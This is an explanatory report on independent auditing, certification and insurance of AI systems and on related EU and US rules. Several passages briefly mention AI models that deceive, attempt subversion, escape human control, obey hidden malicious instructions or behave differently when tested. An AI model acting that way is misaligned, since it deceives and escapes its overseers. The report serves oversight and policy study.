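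Real sessions give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial test does. But a developer has more at stake in a safety ranking than in a ranking of how appealing its answers are, so the fees developers pay Arena matter more. The ARC Prize Foundation promises to disclose every donor, while Arena's commitments for its paid service don't include disclosing which developers pay it or how much.

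## Firms that sell AI assurance, and insurers that rely on it

Arena sells evaluations that help developers improve their models. Other firms sell assurance, a report or certificate that a company can show to its customers and, increasingly, to an insurer. Most buyers are companies that sell software to other businesses. According to the business magazine Inc., meeting a recognised security or privacy standard can decide whether a company wins a contract from a large enterprise or a government. These buyers want their certificates quickly, but their customers would prefer certificates that are hard to get.

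Some sellers, such as ORCAA, which audited HireVue, specialise in AI. Others are certification bodies, such as Britain's BSI, which check companies against published standards on many subjects. The big accounting and consulting firms have far more staff, but they also earn money by helping clients adopt AI. Deloitte, for example, offers clients help with deploying Claude, according to Anthropic.

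### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation assesses the risks of its AI products, makes someone responsible for them and corrects the problems it finds.

The certificate does not show how well any model behaves. For example, a company whose hospital booking chatbot sends one patient in fifty to the wrong clinic could still hold a certificate if it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedure for handling mistakes. A competitor with no certificate might have a better chatbot. The certificate is still of some use to a hospital, because a company with no procedure for handling mistakes will probably handle them badly.

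Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two, according to *Module 5* of StartISO's online course. A company could replace the model behind its chatbot several times in that period. Its procedures should cover each new model, but the certificate does not mean that an outsider has tested that model.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including their competence to assess organisations that develop or use AI (EVS, *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems*, 2025). It came out in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the first certifiers worked without it.

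### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 adds tests of the product itself. Its publisher is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, McKinsey, the Center for AI Safety and METR, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in the company.

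AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and each certificate covers a specific product. Its requirements cover privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must monitor its agent, flag high-risk outputs for a person to review and give users a way to intervene. At least every three months, the company must also have a third party test whether the agent produces harmful outputs, such as deception or dangerous advice, or acts outside its intended purpose.

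Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor, says certification starts with AIUC helping the company fix whatever falls short of the standard. AIUC then attacks the company's agent with realistic scenarios to see whether the agent invents facts, leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input. An auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the product conforms. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor reviews the code, settings and logs of the product in actual use. This is much more access than many auditors of hiring tools in New York received.

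Getting an AIUC-1 certificate typically takes four to ten weeks, and the certificate lasts a year, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes a customer-service agent.

Several well-known products have obtained one:

- ElevenLabs' voice agents
- the customer-service agents of Intercom and Ada
- UiPath's software for automating office work
- the programming tool Cursor, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*.

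The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists Ada and UiPath in its public registry of certified companies (Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Ada* and *Listings for UiPath*). These certificates concern how a product treats its users and do not address METR's question of whether a developer could lose control of an unreleased model.

Each agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts, but passing them all doesn't rule out later failures. If an agent passes all 3,000 prompts in a test, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence (3 ÷ 3,000). At that rate, an agent handling a million similar requests a month would fail about 1,000 times a month. Real attackers also adapt when an attempt fails, so they may succeed more often than a fixed set of prompts.

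### One company in most of the roles

AIUC does much of the work that other certification schemes divide among several organisations.

| Task | Who does it for AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Write and update the standard | AIUC, with advice from security executives and outside bodies |
| Help the company meet it | AIUC |
| Attack the agent in tests | AIUC |
| Examine code, records and procedures | An accredited auditor, such as Schellman |
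| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange insurance | AIUC |
| Pay most or all of a claim | Insurers |

The account of the division between testing and auditing comes from a press release on the website of KBEW 98 Country, an American radio station. Mindgard, which sells AI security tests and so competes for some of the same work, reports that critics object to combining these roles. The objection is still sound, because a tester who has just helped a client fix its product has a reason to find that the fixes worked.

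Outside auditors are a partial safeguard. Schellman says it only assesses the companies it audits and doesn't advise them. BSI also audits companies' operational controls for AIUC-1. But both auditors apply AIUC's standard and need AIUC's accreditation to do so. By contrast, when BSI certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001, Britain's national accreditation body, which did not write the standard, supervises BSI.

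### Why an insurer might want an accurate audit

AIUC uses insurance to address the conflict of interest. ElevenLabs (2026) says that in February 2026 it became the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers the actions of the company's voice agents, and ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent telling a customer something false.

An insurer loses money if it mistakes a dangerous product for a safe one. Suppose a careful company's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a careless company's agent has a 5% chance. The insurer should expect to pay out an average of $10,000 a year on the first and $50,000 on the second. With an accurate audit, it can charge the careless company about five times as much, which gives that company a reason to improve. If a lenient audit makes the two look equally safe and the insurer charges both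 for a 1% risk, it will lose an average of $40,000 a year on the careless one.

AIUC supports its case with historical examples, including Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, the laboratories that tested electrical appliances and the crash tests that car insurers developed (Fortune, 2025). "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," said AIUC's co-founder, Rune Kvist. Toyota does crash-test its own cars, but Kvist is right that buyers also have independent ratings. In the United States, some of the best-known ratings come from an institute that car insurers fund, so its income doesn't depend on carmakers.

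AIUC's cover comes through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks, and Mindgard notes that AIUC earns a commission and doesn't carry the full risk. With a 15% commission on a $10,000 premium, for example, a firm would earn $1,500 whether or not the agent later caused a loss. A podcast with AIUC's other co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, and an auditor from Schellman presents insurance as giving the tester "skin in the game" (Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*). Repeated losses could lead the insurers to drop AIUC, so it has some reason to be strict, but less than if it had to pay the claims.

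### What insurance leaves out

Insurers of AI agents have few past claims to learn from, and the agents keep changing, so an insurer may not discover for years that an audit was too lenient. Car insurers, by contrast, can set prices from millions of past accidents.

It is also not always clear which insurer would pay. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that ordinary business policies were not written with AI agents in mind and that disputes may already be forming. Dedicated policies are becoming more common, but Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, reports that much of the risk is still spread across cover for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and directors' decisions. If an agent gives a client bad advice, the claim may go to an insurer that did not ask for an audit.

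Insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI, which requires no audit. Standard American policies increasingly exclude it, using wording from the Insurance Services Office. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell responded to this gap in coverage with a separate policy on AI agents for small and medium-sized businesses (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

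Every policy has a maximum payment. In January 2026 Armilla AI (2026), which sells AI cover on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. With that limit, an accident that did $1 billion of damage would cost the insurer the same $25 million as one that did $25 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to pay for tests that would prevent only the larger one. It also has little reason to care about harm for which nobody could successfully sue its client.

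Insurance works best when losses are independent, as when a few scattered houses burn down each year and other homeowners' premiums cover the damage. Many AI agents run on the same few models, so one flaw could cause losses at hundreds of companies in the same week. If 400 companies each claimed $25 million, insurers would owe $10 billion. Insurers are likely to respond by lowering limits and adding exclusions, which would leave the worst disasters uninsured. Insurance therefore most strongly supports audits of ordinary mistakes, such as a customer-service agent promising a refund it shouldn't.

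### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work of attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they act as intended and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic, Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access, as METR's do, so they can follow Anthropic's decisions about building and releasing models.

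Anthropic pays for this work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. It also said that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the tool's largest deployment to date. The companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous, they could make it harder for their colleagues to sell those products.

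On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture fails that condition. The letter allows evaluators to accept payment, as long as it doesn't depend on what they find. The signatories include AIUC's Rajiv Dattani and staff of METR and Transluce, which would face less competition if developers followed the rule.

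Anthropic's own test, published in October, is looser. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole does not depend on Anthropic financially. Even if Accenture received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Operational dependence is harder to rule out because so many of Accenture's developers use Claude Code.

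Accenture also has a reason to be strict, because it recommends Claude to clients who would blame the firm for overlooking a serious fault. But that pressure is strongest for faults that clients would notice, such as unreliable code, and much weaker for misbehaviour by a model that only Anthropic uses.

Besides Accenture, METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, are evaluating Anthropic's models. If METR and Accenture examined the same question and published separately, readers could see whether Accenture, which has business ties to Anthropic, reached more favorable conclusions. One comparison would not prove bias, since the two might differ in skill or method.

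### When certificates failed

Certifiers of management systems have missed dangerous products before. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. PIP knew when TÜV would visit and hid the silicone beforehand. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it and that its job had not included testing the implants, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

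An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has a similar weakness, because a company's records can look good while its product is faulty. AIUC-1's tests of the agent itself are an improvement, provided that the company submits the same version it sells.

Some certifiers have also skipped the checks they promised. TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to show they respected visitors' privacy. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had advertised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. AIUC-1's quarterly tests will likewise be of little use unless someone confirms that they happen.

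### Do certified products cause fewer incidents?

The economist Benjamin Edelman's research on TRUSTe's seal shows why this question needs data. He compared websites with and without the seal and found that the certified ones were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a badge that was easy to obtain, so more of them applied. The seal itself probably did not make them worse.

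A demanding certificate could produce the opposite bias. If only careful companies can pass AIUC-1, their agents may cause fewer incidents than other companies' agents, but might have done so without the certificate.

AIUC-1 has a short record because the first policy based on it began only in February 2026. Detecting an effect would also require data on many products. If 2% of uncertified agents caused an insurance claim each year and certification halved that to 1%, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

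Insurers are in the best position to collect this evidence, because they learn of every claim under their policies. They could compare claims before and after a product's certification, or compare certified products with similar ones still waiting for an audit. But an insurer that knows which agents are risky can set better prices than its competitors, so it has a commercial reason to keep the results to itself.

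## Proposals and laws that would set rules for auditors

In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also promised to form internal safety-monitoring teams by the same deadline and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

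The pledges also leave open who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, one of the firms that audit AI agents for AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the September accord behind the pledges does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report.

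Desai's firm would gain from stricter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, openly argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The argument is self-interested, but Gujarat's cheap, unreliable audits show that the danger is real.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Each audit would have one of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

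| Level and confidence | Duration | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, chains of thought, a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
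| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, all relevant staff and decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company tells it about anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, it repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use, but it still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical. If a company had 20 internal AI systems, one of them dangerous, an auditor that examined five at random would have a 75% chance of missing the dangerous one.

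AAL-3 adds compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the amount its declared projects used. If the records accounted for only 80% of the total, the auditor would ask whether the rest had gone into an undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company would also have to pay the auditor. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company is trying to cheat, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty.

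Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. The estimates may be too low, since the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access.

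The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest of the company. For example, an accurate audit of OpenAI's public models would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A finding can also go out of date when a developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

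Under one proposal, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is weaker on this point, because it lets Apollo report a refusal but leaves readers to decide how to interpret it.

### Testing claims or producing evidence

Apollo Research proposes a narrower approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. OpenAI has largely adopted Apollo's four claims about subversion, which can be tested, unlike a claim as vague as "our models are safe." For example, a single confirmed case would disprove the claim that no model has attempted subversion inside the company.

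Proving such a claim is much harder. The method also depends on someone having thought of the right claims. Apollo's four claims would not lead an evaluator to discover that customers were becoming dependent on a chatbot, for example, or that thieves could easily copy a model's weights.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for either approach. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that the talk of verifying and auditing may be "putting the cart before the horse". Her argument has two parts:

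- Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.
- Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to pass it.

Cotra wants outsiders to work like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competing developers, who find it hard to share safety methods privately, could then copy the ones that work. Outside scientists could help write future standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

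The UK AI Security Institute has written that the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough to certify a system as safe, though it considered evaluations valuable for checking companies' claims.

If a developer said that its new model posed little risk, the kind of auditor Brundage and colleagues describe would decide whether the evidence supported that conclusion, and with how much confidence. Apollo would ask for narrower, falsifiable claims and test them. Cotra would publish what the model did and let other scientists draw their own conclusions.

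The two proposals differ mainly in how much readers have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues expect much of the evidence to stay confidential, so they need strict rules about who may judge it. Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want readers to depend on evaluators' judgement of difficult scientific questions.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic raises problems for both positions. Cotra hopes readers will judge the evidence for themselves, but Anthropic's redactions prevented them from doing so. METR also had no agreed method for reaching a verdict from that evidence, and a formal audit opinion would have hidden the uncertainty in its estimate unless the auditor had been as frank as METR was.

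Cotra is probably right that nobody can yet certify that a frontier developer will keep control of its models. Auditors can still check many narrower things, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its internal agents. Cotra also calls verification valuable and expects the industry to need enforceable standards eventually, so the disagreement is partly about what to do first.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, suggests that assessments start with the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, and the models' alignment. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

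### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 deals with the terms on which evaluators work. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Joy Buolamwini, whose audits began the campaign over facial analysis. The AI Evaluator Forum set out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
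2. Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and must do so within a limited time.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
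5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with relevant staff.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fully meets them.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR takes no fee and faces no veto, but Accenture also sells Claude | Apollo, METR and Transluce reach their own conclusions, while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers |
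| Several evaluators | METR, Accenture and SecureBio | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Openness | Redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Transluce can appeal to a board committee |
| Protection from retaliation | METR has its own donors, but Anthropic can end the arrangement | METR and Transluce take no fee, but OpenAI decides whether to extend the pilots |
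| Employee-like access | Yes, for METR and Accenture | No, access is limited to agreed subjects |

Anthropic's terms come closer to meeting the conditions on access and redaction, while OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce includes a clear route to the board. Both companies offer weak protection from retaliation, since even a promise not to sue would not stop either from choosing a different auditor the next year.

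### Who counts as independent?

The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR used it for the "Frontier Risk Report", and Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were also early adopters. Among other things, the standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

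The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 leaves large gaps. One of its questions is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the company last month, or hopes to work there next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the four years before submission as relevant.

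He gives examples from published evaluations:

- One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job at the time.
- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's "Frontier Risk Report", which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses its competitor OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the work.

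None of these cases proves that an evaluator changed a finding. METR deserves some credit in the first, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures. But a reader who looked only at the checklist would have seen a reassuring "no". Adding a question about the past few years and any current talks about a job would easily fix this.

Beyond disclosure, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Apollo Research already removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being tested. Strict versions of these rules would exclude many of the people who know how frontier developers work, so they could make auditors more independent but less skilled.

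Rules about past employment cannot remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back by the developer. Bak-Coleman makes this objection to AEF-1, and the investigators at OpenAI admitted feeling that pressure. The pressure would be weaker if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

### Europe's rules for model evaluators

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside evaluation of frontier models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole European market, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must find another way to show that it complies.

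The code's safety chapter requires a developer to have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer sends their reports to the Commission's AI Office and explains why it chose those evaluators.

The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process, which might apply to a smaller, weaker version of an existing model. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. In that second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

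The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators exist, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept. Preventing this depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines the explanation. The terms "qualified" and "independent" also need clearer definitions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about that subject.

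After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model for research, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They must not retaliate against evaluators for their findings. These requirements partly overlap with the Forum's fourth condition, but are backed by a regulator.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require access to the model through an API or to its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model's sale in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

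The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the Act requires them to be independent of every AI developer. Under the code's ordinary procedure, the developer chooses the evaluator, but an appointment by the Commission would take that choice away from the company, as the Gujarat experiment did.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as removing illegal content, explaining how they recommend content, and reducing risks to children and elections.

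The law forbids audit fees that depend on the result. It also bars firms that have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous year, or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. These rules are much more detailed than New York's for hiring software, but they still let the platform choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat.

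In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, the accounting firm EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok and FTI Consulting audited X. Auditors can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Many platforms received a negative opinion overall, so the auditors were willing to fault their clients.

A negative opinion is a poor measure of how badly a platform performed, because failing a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that met 49 of its 50 duties would get the same result as one that met ten. Readers have to look through hundreds of pages of separate conclusions to tell the two apart.

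Critics have also complained about the quality of the audits. The law uses broad terms such as "reasonable" and "effective", and auditors often relied on the platform's own definition of what a duty required. An auditor could conclude that a platform had followed its own procedure without checking whether the procedure protected anyone. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, though these were among the duties that most interested readers.

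The same problems could arise in frontier AI, where standards are even less settled. A company could write a safety policy that is too weak, and an accounting firm could accurately confirm that the company followed it.

The Digital Services Act handles the follow-up to an audit better than most AI arrangements do. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or to justify doing something else. The platform can remove confidential material from the public report, but the Commission receives the complete version. When Anthropic redacts a METR report, no regulator automatically receives the unredacted version.

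### American laws and proposals

No American law in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

| Measure | Status | Duty concerning outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose how the developer uses them |
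| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure |
| California's SB 813 | Stalled in the state senate in 2025 | None for developers that did not seek certification |
| *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Includes a part on independent verification |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |

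SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. It could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the published framework.

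If a company's framework says that outsiders will test every major model, the state can enforce that promise, which would otherwise be voluntary. The law may also encourage companies to promise less.

New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely. The amended act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office to oversee developers. Both laws rely on disclosure and do not require an audit.

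Under SB 813, California would have licensed private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations, to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would have been voluntary. To encourage it, an early version of the bill gave certified developers a legal defence in lawsuits over injuries that their AI had helped cause.

Supporters argue that specialised private bodies could update technical rules faster than a legislature, while the state could withdraw the licence of any body that was too lax. But if developers could choose among several bodies, the bodies would have a reason to offer easy standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, if certification gave developers a legal shield, an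 injured person could lose in court because a body had issued a certificate carelessly.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a federal discussion draft with no legal force, groups transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection in one subtitle. For now, federal policy on outside audits is based on the White House accord. Duball describes the government's approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

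Two proposals would put another body between developers and their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that inspects American financial auditors. It could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now either test their own systems or choose who does. Funding evaluators addresses more of the problem than accrediting them, since accreditation alone would let each developer choose the most lenient accredited firm.

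### Too few auditors, too much expense

A legal duty to hire an auditor does little good if no competent auditor is available. Six companies are now looking for auditors to meet the same deadline, and the same few organisations keep appearing in this field. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A rush could lead companies to hire large consultancies with plenty of staff but little experience of testing frontier models.

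Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists, for example in biology or computer security, so no single organisation would need every skill. Desai similarly argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while traditional auditors know how to check a company's controls and records. Automation could help with repetitive tests, but in the investigation at OpenAI, AI assistants made mistakes that people had to catch.

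Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million. It would be a serious burden for a startup with revenue of $5 million, and Desai warns against standards that smaller companies cannot afford. A law can avoid burdening these companies by covering only the developers whose models pose the greatest risks.

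Developers may worry more about staff time and secrecy than about fees. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents them, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and describes them as a complement to internal ones. Under that wording, each company can decide when an outside assessment is appropriate, a choice that a legal duty would remove.

### Capture and false reassurance

Developers could also gain influence over the rules. They employ many of the experts, control access to their systems and could help write the standards. Smaller competitors would then face requirements designed around the largest companies' existing practices. Public funding, cooling-off periods and a regulator that selects the auditor would reduce this influence but not remove it entirely, because regulators also depend on developers for technical information.

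Assurance levels are meant to keep a clean report from creating false confidence, but they work only if people read them. A company could easily use "AAL-1" to advertise its product, although the label means that the auditor would probably not have detected deliberate concealment. A plainer label, such as "three-week test of one model", would be harder to misread.

Supporters reply that without audits, people would have to rely on the developer's own account, which can be just as falsely reassuring. This is a good reason to have audits, but it does not justify giving companies a legal defence or lighter inspection for passing a weak audit.

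### Do the evaluators think too much alike?

Another objection concerns the evaluators' beliefs. Several leading organisations have staff or donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and people who move between jobs.

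If these complaints are right, people who already fear losing control of AI might exaggerate that risk, while people with friends or future employers at a developer might play it down. METR's reports do not clearly show either bias. METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it harshly criticised the company's arguments.

A shared outlook could have more influence over which questions evaluators ask. The four assessments at OpenAI concern subversion, deception, manipulation and other misbehaviour by models. None is about wrongful arrests or discrimination against job applicants, harms that affect people now. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

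The Forum's letter partly answers this by asking developers to bring in evaluators with different viewpoints. Its signatories also disagree about AI's dangers. They include Buolamwini, who has focused on discrimination, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts predictions that AI will soon escape human control. The letter adds that embedded evaluators should not replace wider access for independent researchers. That access matters here because developers decide whom to invite into their offices. Buolamwini and Gebru could choose their own question and test the products without an invitation.
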